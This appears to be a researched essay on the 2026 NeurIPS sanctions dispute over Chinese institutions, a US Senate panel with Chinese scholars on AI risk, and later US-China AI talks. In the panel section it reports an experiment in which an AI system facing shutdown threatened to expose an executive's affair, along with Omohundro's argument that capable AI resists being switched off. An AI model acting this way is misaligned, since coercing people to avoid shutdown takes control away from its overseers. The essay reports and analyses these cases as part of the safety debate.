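The NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference, is a non-profit registered in California. On March 23, it published a handbook for authors submitting to the December conference in Sydney. According to the handbook, American law prohibited the foundation from providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so it would reject their papers.

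The handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. The tool's database contained dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, was also affected. The Wire China interpreted the rule as covering the companies' collaborators too, which would include university researchers who wrote papers with them.

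On March 25, the CCF called on Chinese researchers to withhold their papers and refuse to serve as reviewers or area chairs. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, who declined senior roles, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who declined to review for the first time since 2020. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on March 26 that she would not referee papers. She had no link to a listed institution and was not a citizen of a sanctioned country.

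The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, condemned NeurIPS the same day. It said the rule "introduces political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). CAST stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS and redirected the funds to domestic conferences and to foreign ones that respected Chinese academics. It also stopped counting NeurIPS papers as qualifying research in its own funding programs. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, CAST would still acknowledge the papers' academic impact if Chinese academic societies had evaluated them.

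NeurIPS posted a vague response on X on March 26 and a full apology the next day. In the apology, NeurIPS (2026) explained that the linked tool covered far more restrictions than the foundation had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations.

It is hard to tell how much the Chinese protests contributed to the correction. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* dates CAST's financial measures to March 26, but Reuters dates them to Friday, March 27, the day of the apology. If Reuters is right, the measures could have had little influence, but the CCF's call and the first refusals to review came earlier. NeurIPS may also be telling the truth about the mistake and still have corrected it faster because reviewers were leaving.

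*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that the threat to withhold reviews was especially serious. A conference that receives fewer papers can accept a larger share of them, but if it loses reviewers, its decisions get worse. The same analysis estimates that mainland institutions produce only 12 to 15 percent of accepted papers. That looks too low beside the Carnegie Endowment's count of authors, so Chinese researchers may have had more bargaining power than the analysis suggests, though they had little formal power. The foundation's public 2025 list of board members included nobody from a mainland institution, but the 2026 organizing committee has members from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

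### What the sanctions lists cover

The dispute centered on the difference between two OFAC lists. The United States freezes the assets of anyone on the stricter list, Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN), and bars American people and organizations from providing them with services. The other list names companies that the United States associates with China's military and surveillance industries. Americans may not trade these companies' publicly listed securities, but the list does not restrict academic services. OFAC's search tool shows entries from both lists, so an author who looked up Huawei would have found a match and could reasonably have concluded that NeurIPS would reject the company's papers.

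The Entity List is separate from both and belongs to the Commerce Department.

| List | Main legal effect | Chinese examples | Position at NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list (Treasury) | Frozen assets and a ban on nearly all dealings with Americans | About 873 entities, by Tang's count | Ineligible before and after the correction |
| Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (Treasury) | Ban on American trade in the companies' securities | Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC | Apparently ineligible on March 23, eligible since March 27 |
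| Entity List (Commerce) | Limits on exports of American technology | Huawei, Beijing Academy of AI | Not a ground for exclusion under the corrected rule |

The SDN list includes Chinese companies that the United States accuses of trading illegally with Iran or supplying the Russian army, as well as the drug traffickers and terrorist groups that The Wire China describes as its targets. Few of the companies are likely to submit papers on machine learning, and Caixin Global reports that the list included no Chinese universities in late March.

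Some Chinese coverage confused the lists. Tang describes the original rule as a ban on SDN entities, and an AI-generated digest on Caixin Global's page lists Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and SMIC as SDN entities. Anyone who believed this would have thought the correction changed nothing, because NeurIPS still rejects papers from SDN entities. The confusion may have helped prolong the anger after March 27.

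NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, which sets out the corrected rule, excludes anyone whom the foundation "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN", but doesn't define affiliation. It is therefore unclear whether the rule excludes a professor with a part-time post at a listed company. The page also mistakenly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

It is also unsettled whether American law treats peer review as a service. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba. That decision supports a narrow reading of the law, but it concerned countries, not people or companies on the SDN list. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that, under strict conditions, letting a sanctioned person speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service.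 Reviewers, unlike an audience, suggest changes that can improve a paper, so NeurIPS could not safely rely on that settlement.

Chinese researchers had seen a similar dispute in 2019. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body that publishes many journals, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The CCF protested then as well. The IEEE lifted the restriction after the Commerce Department clarified that its export rules did not cover peer review. In 2026 no government department gave NeurIPS such an assurance. The foundation changed its own reading of the law, and could change it again if OFAC became stricter.

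### After the apology

The apology did not satisfy CAST. In mid-April, The Wire China reported that CAST still would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when assessing scientists' work. It is unclear whether CAST has since restored recognition.

Authors had to decide whether to submit by the deadline in May. A researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that the choice was difficult, partly because the paper's collaborators worked in different countries and companies and had different priorities. Another scientist in China, a former area chair, said that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that others would consider a NeurIPS paper "politically incorrect" and that it would harm their careers. If so, some people stayed away for reasons beyond CAST's funding rules.

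The conference opens on December 6, so nobody yet knows how many researchers from China will attend. The submission figures that would show the boycott's effect are also missing. NeurIPS (2026) reported in August that it had received 477 proposals for workshops, the smaller meetings attached to the conference. That was significantly more than in 2025, but NeurIPS did not break the number down by country. Workshop proposals are a weak measure of the boycott anyway, because a few organizers can submit one without risking a student's main paper of the year.

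IJCAI, held in Bremen in August, offers a rough comparison. The CCF had moved it from its top class to the second, so a paper there counted for less toward promotion, but authors in China still sent in most of the submissions. 雷峰网 concludes that people may have overestimated how much the CCF's classes affect researchers' decisions. The NeurIPS boycott could have had more effect, because defying it could make researchers look disloyal, while publishing at a lower-ranked conference only earns them less credit.

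The speakers' program suggests that relations have improved. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), published in Chinese four days before the conference opened, announces that Tie-Yan Liu will give an invited talk in Sydney. Liu heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing and previously spent more than twenty years at Microsoft Research. According to the article, no serving scholar from a mainland university or research institute had given an invited talk at the main conference before. It presents the invitation as a chance for mainland institutions to join international discussion. A Chinese outlet would probably be less enthusiastic if attendance were still politically awkward, but one prominent speaker is poor evidence about thousands of ordinary authors.

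### Visas and the 2024 keynote

The correction did not address visas, which probably keep more researchers from China away from conferences than sanctions do. Visa refusals kept Chinese authors away from IJCAI this year. The conference will meet in Kyoto in 2027, and its organizers are considering program changes that would help more people from China take part.

NeurIPS has spread its 2026 conference over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and asked authors where they would like to present. This gives people who cannot get an American visa two other options. But NetEase reports that the sites have different themes, with Sydney concentrating on science and industry, Paris on theory and mathematics, and Atlanta on the effects of AI on society. Someone from China who wants to hear the invited talks on social effects in person will need to enter the United States, where visa rules for Chinese scholars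 have become stricter. They may also need permission to leave China if they work for a leading AI company.

The problem also affects researchers who aren't Chinese. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because American visas took so much time. Roudi and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, both support moving conferences out of the United States if that would exclude fewer people. A foreign venue would help with visas but not with sanctions, since the 2026 rule applied to a conference in Sydney because the NeurIPS foundation is American.

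Researchers who do reach the conference can still feel unwelcome. At NeurIPS 2024 in Vancouver, Rosalind Picard of MIT gave a keynote with a slide about a student expelled from a top university for using AI. The slide identified the student as Chinese and quoted the student's excuse that nobody at school had taught morals or values. Picard added that most Chinese people she knew were honest. An audience member pointed out that the talk mentioned no other nationality, and photographs of the slide spread quickly online. Picard and NeurIPS both apologized.

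The slide concerned one student and kept nobody out, so it did far less direct harm than a visa refusal. But many Chinese researchers remembered fifteen months later that it had happened at the same conference, so they had some reason to doubt that the handbook was merely a lawyer's error.

### The knowledge-transfer objection

Some Americans would see the original rule as too weak, because they worry that open conferences pass useful knowledge to a rival's companies and armed forces. A paper describes a method that worked, but it seldom records the failed attempts or all the small adjustments that made the difference, which people share in conversation. The study of chemists by Qiu and colleagues gives this some support, because American scientists made more use of Chinese work when they were likely to know its authors. Contact could equally help Chinese scientists use American work.

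Peer review also gives a Huawei team that submits a paper free help from experts at other organizations, who point out errors and suggest better experiments. Any advance that lets Chinese developers do more with Huawei's chips could weaken American export controls. Tarun Chhabra, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described a further "asymmetry" in CSET's *1 big thing AI is getting caught up in politics*. The Chinese government can direct companies to work on a problem it considers urgent, while the American government has to persuade them. On this view, helping a Chinese company can end up helping the Chinese army, whatever the company's staff intended.

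There is much more evidence of contact than of harm. MERICS, a German research institute on China, cites a database with 64,325 AI publications written jointly by Chinese and American researchers between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times as many as British and American researchers wrote together. The total does not show who learned more from whom, or whether any of the work had a military use. A clearer case came in 2024, when researchers linked to the Chinese army described a military chatbot based on Llama, a model they could get without attending a conference because Meta had released it for anyone to download.

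The main reply to the objection is that the March rule would have stopped Huawei from publishing its own findings at NeurIPS while leaving it free to read everyone else's. NeurIPS papers are free online, and anyone the conference rejects can still post a paper on the internet. The rule would have deprived American researchers of some information and Huawei of some reviews. Chinese companies could build on the Transformer because Google published it, but leading American companies now publish much less, so their most valuable methods seldom reach a conference.

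Knowledge also moves out of China. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had changed practices elsewhere in the industry. American companies have more to lose from separation than they did when China's models were far behind, because the gap is now down to months and two-fifths of NeurIPS authors are in China.

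Opponents of exclusion also warn that it will divide researchers into separate communities, and there are signs of this. In April, CAST and other national bodies were asking organizers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive. In a social media post, Lijun Wu, a member of the NeurIPS 2026 organizing committee, called for a more equal system of academic evaluation and wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If China's best researchers begin to present at home, foreigners will have to read Chinese or travel to China to follow their work.

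But the separation started well before the dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that joint AI research between China and the United States peaked in 2019. Possible causes of the decline include visa restrictions, the pandemic and the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage under the first Trump administration that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Mengye Ren of New York University, who was communications chair for NeurIPS 2025, says people now worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

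The citation gaps that Zhao and colleagues found at NeurIPS suggest that a shared conference does not guarantee contact either. Authors in China have continued to publish in American-run venues even as joint work declined. Their share of articles published by the American-based Association for Computing Machinery has doubled since 2020, to 40 percent. Exclusion would probably deepen an existing division more than create a new one.

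The knowledge-transfer objection is therefore a weak reason to refuse papers. It is stronger against joint projects, long research visits and hiring staff with secret knowledge, because people then work together for months and learn things that papers don't contain.

### Technical conferences and the safety debate

Even a conference open to everyone may add little to the debate about AI risk. Most NeurIPS papers deal with technical questions, and a researcher can present one and answer questions about it without mentioning regulation or loss of control. Liu's talk in Sydney is about turning experience from factories, laboratories and business decisions into material that AI can keep learning from. In one example, 300 AI agents worked together for two months on the later training stages of a model with about 400 billion parameters.

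That example bears on safety because the first of the Beijing red lines concerns AI systems that improve AI without human approval. A listener could ask who supervised the 300 agents and what the agents were allowed to change. These questions are more concrete than most that officials discuss, and Liu may be able to answer them from direct knowledge.

Other speakers will address safety and ethics more directly. Satinder Singh, of Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan, will speak about making AI agents follow human values and instructions. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, will discuss how generative AI could deprive people of knowledge. Researchers from China have occasionally taken part in broader discussions at the conference. In 2023, Tang Jie of Tsinghua joined Percy Liang of Stanford and others on an invited panel about developing large models.

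The NeurIPS position paper track is the most obvious route from technical research into the wider debate, because it requires no invitation and uses the anonymous review that Chinese authors already know. In the 2026 organizing committee list, none of the chairs of this track or of ethics review is affiliated with a Chinese institution.

During the dispute, Western readers heard mostly from institutions rather than from individual researchers in China. The Wire China's two interviewees in China spoke anonymously, and Wu's views came from a social media post. The academics who gave interviews under their own names worked in the United States or Australia. The Transmitter quoted scientists in New York, London and Singapore. The boycott was a delicate subject because opposing it meant disagreeing with an official body. This caution may not extend to AI risk, on which senior Chinese scientists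 have often spoken openly. For younger researchers, a conversation after a talk may be easier than an interview, but only the people present will hear it.

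## Two Chinese scholars on a Capitol Hill panel, April 2026

On the evening of April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held a discussion in the US Capitol on the dangers of AI. It gave two scholars in Beijing, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, a chance to address American voters and legislators, few of whom follow AI research conferences such as NeurIPS. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and was livestreamed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Xue Lan and Yi Zeng joined by video at 7 a.m. Beijing time on April 30. The other speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who had recently founded Evitable, a non-profit that disputes the idea that superintelligence is inevitable.

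Xue and Zeng regularly attend IDAIS, so they were used to speaking with Western scientists. They also hold official posts. Xue chairs the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which China's science ministry backs, and Zeng is a member. Zeng also runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sanders mentioned the committee when introducing them, so viewers knew about it from the start. The following week, the China newsletter Pekingnology published a full transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

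### Zeng on proof, human faults and altruism

Sanders began by asking whether scientists exaggerate when they warn that AI could destroy humanity. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. Zeng did not think such warnings were exaggerated. He said nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe, or a practical method for doing it, and he recalled the 2025 statement against building it.

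Zeng also described a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. In his view, companies want people to believe that current AI understands them, and sometimes that it is conscious, when it only processes information. He argued that people who believe this will not know when or how AI may hurt them. Zeng said that when he told a journalist AI has no real emotions, the journalist replied, "I just don't believe you."

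Zeng's most technical claim was that a completely safe AI may be impossible. He based it on the work of the German mathematician David Hilbert, who in the 1920s hoped to derive all of mathematics from a set of formal rules. Hilbert wanted the rules to be complete (able to prove or disprove every mathematical statement), consistent (free of contradictions) and decidable (so that a mechanical procedure could determine whether any given statement followed from them). In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided and cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every possible computer program, whether the program will ever stop. Zeng concluded that developers should try to make AI as safe as they can, since they may never have a mathematical proof that it is perfectly safe.

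Zeng was probably right that nobody can prove today's models safe, but this follows less directly from Gödel's and Turing's results than he implied. Turing showed that no single test works on every possible program, but a proof about one particular program may still be possible, and engineers do prove that some software meets its specification. Someone might therefore design an AI with provable safety in mind, as Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley hopes to do. The main obstacles for today's models are practical. Nobody can define "safe" precisely for a system that acts in the world, and the models are too large and too poorly understood for existing methods of proof.

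Zeng compared AI to a mirror in reply to Tegmark's story about an experiment. An AI system learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m., found evidence in the company's email that the responsible executive was having an affair, and threatened to tell the executive's wife. Zeng said such behavior does not really come from AI. While building a safety test called ForesightSafety Bench, his institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for every one. He said AI learns these behaviors from human data and repeats them, so people should deal with the bad examples in the data before superintelligence arrives.

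Tegmark had just given a different explanation. He cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's prediction, made almost 20 years ago, that a sufficiently smart AI with any goal will resist being shut down, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. If Omohundro is right, cleaner data would remove some methods, such as blackmail, but not the reason for using them. Zeng's 94 classes don't settle the question, because people drew up the list and would naturally think first of harms they already knew from other people. The panel did not discuss the difference, although it affects what developers should do.

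Zeng "respectfully" disagreed with Krueger about what superintelligence would mean for people. Krueger had compared it to summoning an alien species and said that people regularly destroy other animals' habitats, so a more intelligent species would probably do the same to people. Sanders then read out Zeng's statement that a future superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and asked what it meant. Zeng replied that people could learn to treat other animals better, and that AI could learn altruism from their example. He hoped for a "symbiotic society" of people, AI and animals. He also cited Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that knowing what is right and doing it belong together. In Zeng's view, current AI can do neither because it has no real understanding of good and evil.

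Krueger and Zeng agreed more than this exchange suggests. Krueger answered that he also thought the future could be great, but that people needed more time. Zeng said an altruistic AI would require a scientific breakthrough, so neither of them trusts present methods. Zeng's hope is harder to assess than Krueger's fear, because Zeng did not explain how better treatment of animals would change what a machine does. He was also speaking live in a second language, and some of his sentences are hard to follow even in print, so a translated essay would have conveyed his ideas better.

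### Xue on international efforts and China's rules

Xue has spent his career studying science and technology policy. Sanders asked him whether countries had cooperated effectively on AI, as they had on nuclear war and pandemics. Xue said they had tried, but not enough. He mentioned the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, the scientific panel and dialogue at the United Nations, and many regional and bilateral initiatives, and called these efforts fragmented. He gave three reasons: the risks are so uncertain that people cannot foresee the effects of their actions, the technology changes much faster than the rules, and rivalry makes it hard for the leading countries to design effective safeguards together.

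Later Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate AI. Xue called its approach "agile" and "adaptive". He used "agile" to mean that regulators act quickly, accept that the first version of a rule will have gaps, and fill them later. Government and companies are supposed to stop playing "cat and mouse" and identify risks together, and officials avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. He used "adaptive" to mean that China developed its rules in stages instead of trying to write a single comprehensive law. Xue's committee first drafted general principles. The government then passed laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and added narrower rules as new products appeared, including temporary measures for generative AI. Companies also made voluntary safety commitments, which several updated at a conference in Shanghai in 2025. Xue admitted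 that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

Zeng added the recent example of interim rules that ten Chinese ministries had issued on AI services that imitate people. Among other things, the rules restrict emotionally close interactions with children. The rules were relevant to the American debate because Tegmark had told the panel about a boy in the United States who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Tegmark also said that American law regulates AI less than sandwiches.

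An American viewer could have learned that China has many rules, made piece by piece and often changed by officials, but not that they have a political purpose. When Sanders asked about children, Xue spoke of keeping information safe and accurate. He did not mention that the standards for Chinese chatbots list violations of "core socialist values" as the first risk. Nobody on the panel asked about censorship. A reader who commented on the transcript wished that someone had asked the Chinese speakers about the danger of political elites using AI to make their rule permanent.

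### The race narrative

The most common argument in Washington against regulating AI is that doing so would help China win. Members of both parties make this argument. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has said the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Sanders's proposal to halt the construction of data centers "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. Krueger told the panel that whenever he calls for a slowdown, people usually respond by asking about China.

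Xue said the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. He accepted that many leading companies come from these two countries, but argued that a disruptive innovation elsewhere could transform the industry, as has happened in other industries. He preferred to speak of a global race to develop the best model that is also safe and reliable. He said that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", and so proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together despite their political rivalry, beginning with safety standards, technology and protocols.

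This is a weak description of the present. The best models from the two countries are only months apart, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. They are competing now, even if a third country could one day overtake both. Xue's better point is that competition does not rule out cooperation on particular dangers, which people who believe there is a race can also accept.

Tegmark criticized the race on different grounds. He argued that no one benefits from winning it, because whoever builds superintelligence first will be the first to lose control of it. He said governments do not want to be overthrown by a machine, so each has its own reason to hold back and to stop others. He noted that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not trust each other, but both knew that nuclear war would be suicide.

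This argument applies more widely than Xue's, because it would hold even if only two countries were racing. But it works only if both governments believe superintelligence is uncontrollable. In the Cold War, leaders had seen what nuclear weapons could do. A government that expects to control its own system still has a reason to hurry, and so does one that merely suspects its rival expects to control theirs.

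### Shared warnings and official themes

The two Chinese speakers made many of the same points as Tegmark and Krueger. All four wanted the two countries to cooperate and thought the warnings about extinction were justified, so the audience would have heard those warnings even without the video link to Beijing. The Western speakers were more alarmed. Tegmark put the risk of a collapse of civilization well above 20 percent if companies continue without regulation, and Krueger put the danger above 50 percent if nobody acts. Krueger also argued most strongly for stopping.

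Other remarks matched the position of the Chinese government. Xue wanted the United States and China to help poorer countries gain access to AI, and a week later a Chinese vice minister promoted China's role in UN frameworks for the technology. Xue also called for cooperation despite rivalry and described China as balancing innovation with safety, as a Chinese diplomat might have. In November, Xi urged the two countries to work together on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

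But Zeng did more than repeat the official line. He warned about loss of control almost three months before Xi's first known public mention of it. He also goes further than Beijing in believing that work on superintelligence should stop until someone can make it safe. Beijing dismissed an American proposal for a slowdown in September. Neither Zeng nor Xue claimed that Chinese companies would accept a pause, and Sanders did not ask them whether they would. That was a missed opportunity, because many Americans consider that question decisive.

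The two men therefore made a modest contribution to the American debate: Zeng's comparison with a mirror, his hopes for an altruistic AI, and an insider's outline of Chinese regulation. Their presence probably mattered more to the organizers than any single idea, because it let an American audience see two prominent Chinese scholars take the danger seriously.

### The foreign-influence objection

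Critics objected before the panel began. Fox News reported that Sanders faced scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese AI governance officials while supporting policies that would hold back American companies. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to ban the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes wider rules. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with a foreign adversary. Representative Pat Harrigan pointed out that China had just blocked Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus. He wrote that China was shutting American companies out of its best AI while Sanders was offering it "a seat at the table".

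Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The Washington Post editorial "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous" argued against Sanders's approach to cooperation and said that Zeng and Xue had made the case for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. The transcript offers little support for that description. Xue listed UN bodies among the efforts that were not working well enough, and Zeng mentioned the UN only to recall a briefing he had given to the Security Council.

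Wong (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, makes Bessent's point more carefully, placing the panel within a diplomatic campaign by Beijing to shape how the world governs AI. Norms and standards for AI are not yet settled, and a country that sets them can strengthen its own technological lead even if the rules are reasonable.

Together, these points make a serious case even if neither man is lying. The Chinese government doesn't have to tell scholars what to say if it can decide who speaks abroad. It could let those who sincerely worry about AI address Americans and silence anyone who criticizes China's own conduct. If the warnings persuaded Congress to slow American companies, China would gain time without slowing its own companies. Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026) expresses the worry that the United States might slow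 down "while Beijing leans on the gas".

Some critics went further. In *Bernie the Dupe*, written for The Wall Street Journal's opinion newsletter, Butler called Sanders China's "useful AI idiot" and compared him to Henry Wallace, a former vice president whose 1948 presidential campaign, Butler wrote, was run by communists. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centers through Sanders.

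The best evidence of actual Chinese interference came in late June, when OpenAI published a report on covert influence operations. One group of accounts originating in China had used OpenAI's models to write social media comments and make images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. Another had produced criticism of American tariffs, with instructions to leave Xi out and include only Trump. OpenAI has an interest in defending data centers, but it could also see directly what the accounts had typed. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, connects OpenAI's report to the panel.

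These findings show that people in China have tried to influence American opinion on AI, but do not connect Xue or Zeng to the attempt. The fake accounts complained about electricity prices, while neither man mentioned data centers. Sanders had introduced the bill on data centers a month before the panel, so the panel cannot have inspired it. As Rosen acknowledges, OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the accounts. The panel was also public, unlike a covert campaign. The chair named the speakers' government posts, and anyone can check the recording.

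The concern about selection is harder to answer. It helps somewhat that Sanders invited the two men, but he could choose only from people who were willing and able to appear. A scholar who thought Chinese regulation was mainly a tool of censorship would probably not have said so on a US senator's livestream. American viewers heard from two of the best-connected people in Chinese AI policy without being told how unusual the two men were.

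### Replies from Sanders and former officials

Sanders answered that the president was about to do the same thing. He told reporters before the event that if "President Trump can sit down with President Xi", scientists from the two countries could sit down too (quoted in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). He added that competition with China did not rule out cooperation to make AI safe. The comparison with Trump answers the claim that contact is disloyal in itself. It is a weaker response to Bessent's worry about influence, because a president meets a rival to bargain, while a panel is meant to persuade the public.

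Sanders has also turned the argument about affiliations against the critics. When the Post called one of his proposals his "worst idea yet", Sanders replied that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, was spending $200 billion on AI and robotics, according to Common Dreams. Readers should know about Bezos's stake, but it doesn't refute the editorial, just as a scholar's seat on a Chinese committee doesn't refute a warning about superintelligence.

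Former American officials have offered a more hard-headed defense of talking to China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports on an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at the event that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She added that refusing to talk would make it harder for Americans to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. On this view, talks are useful even if they never lead to an agreement.

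Chu was speaking about government dialogue, so the argument only slightly supports the Sanders panel. Most of what Xue described was already public, and neither he nor Zeng revealed anything about what Chinese companies were building. An analyst could learn more from a closed meeting with engineers. Chu's frankness about vulnerabilities may also give Chinese participants a reason to say less. Still, the panel had some value to a careful listener because it showed how two government advisers present their country's policy to foreigners and what they leave out.

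### Whether the speakers' posts discredit what they said

An official post should affect how much listeners trust a person's word, but some claims can be checked without relying on anyone's word, and if they hold up, the speaker's employer is irrelevant. A mathematician can check what Gödel and Turing proved, and Zeng's argument has the same gap whoever makes it. Researchers can examine the 94 classes of threat, and lawyers can read the Chinese rules that Xue listed.

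Viewers had to rely on the speaker for other claims, such as Xue's statement that China's system had supported its AI industry "in a balanced way". Xue chairs the committee that drafted the system's founding principles, so he was partly assessing his own work. That is a good reason to look for other evidence, though it is hard for outsiders to find out how officials enforce the rules. Xue also admitted that there were weaknesses, but this would have been more useful if he had named one.

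The posts also made the two men more useful witnesses on certain questions. Xue knows how Chinese officials think about regulation because he advises them. A researcher with no ties to the state could have spoken more independently but would have known much less. Zeng told the panel that scientists must keep a "very independent role" and speak for the truth, not for benefit, and noted that all four speakers came from science or science policy. He overstated the panel's independence, since two of the speakers sit on a Chinese government committee and the other two founded organizations that campaign on AI risk.

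Public argument about the panel focused on who the speakers were. Fox News published its article before either man spoke. It also got Zeng's name wrong, calling him "Yi" in one place and "Li" in another. Broadband Breakfast credited Xue with a Security Council briefing that Zeng had described as his own, and Sanders with a polling figure that Tegmark had cited. Pekingnology said it had published the transcript so that people could see what the speakers had said.

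### The government talks of 2026

Trump went to Beijing in May for a summit with Xi. In a statement on May 11, Sanders recalled the scientists' warnings at the Capitol and welcomed the news that the two leaders planned to discuss AI. He wanted them to let top scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" (Sanders, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). The governments agreed to new talks on AI safety after the summit, but by July they had announced few details.

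On September 3, Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence, the first such proposal from a prominent American politician, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Trump administration was preparing a much narrower measure. On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI (eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026)). The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". China's commerce ministry described them as a first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting earlier talks under President Joe Biden.

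Xi visited the White House later that week. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts side by side, and they differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese version called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The term could easily mislead someone who had watched the panel, where superintelligence meant a future system far more capable than people, which Zeng wanted nobody to build yet.

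玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, described the Chinese plans in unusual detail in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It expected officials to discuss three topics in November. They would try to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and the consequences of failing to report them. They would also discuss how to involve more countries. The Chinese government was more guarded in public. When a journalist asked the foreign ministry on October 8 when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend, the spokesperson referred the question to another department, Wall Street News reported.

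In a speech in New York on November 10, Treasury Secretary Bessent promoted the dialogue, saying the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He presented this as a way to reduce shared risks while competing for supremacy, which is close to Xue's idea of safe zones. His position had changed less than this suggests, because in April he had objected to other countries setting the standard, and an exchange between governments leaves each free to set its own. But someone who accepts that the two countries should compare safety tests can no longer object to the panel just because it discussed safety with Chinese experts.

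Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

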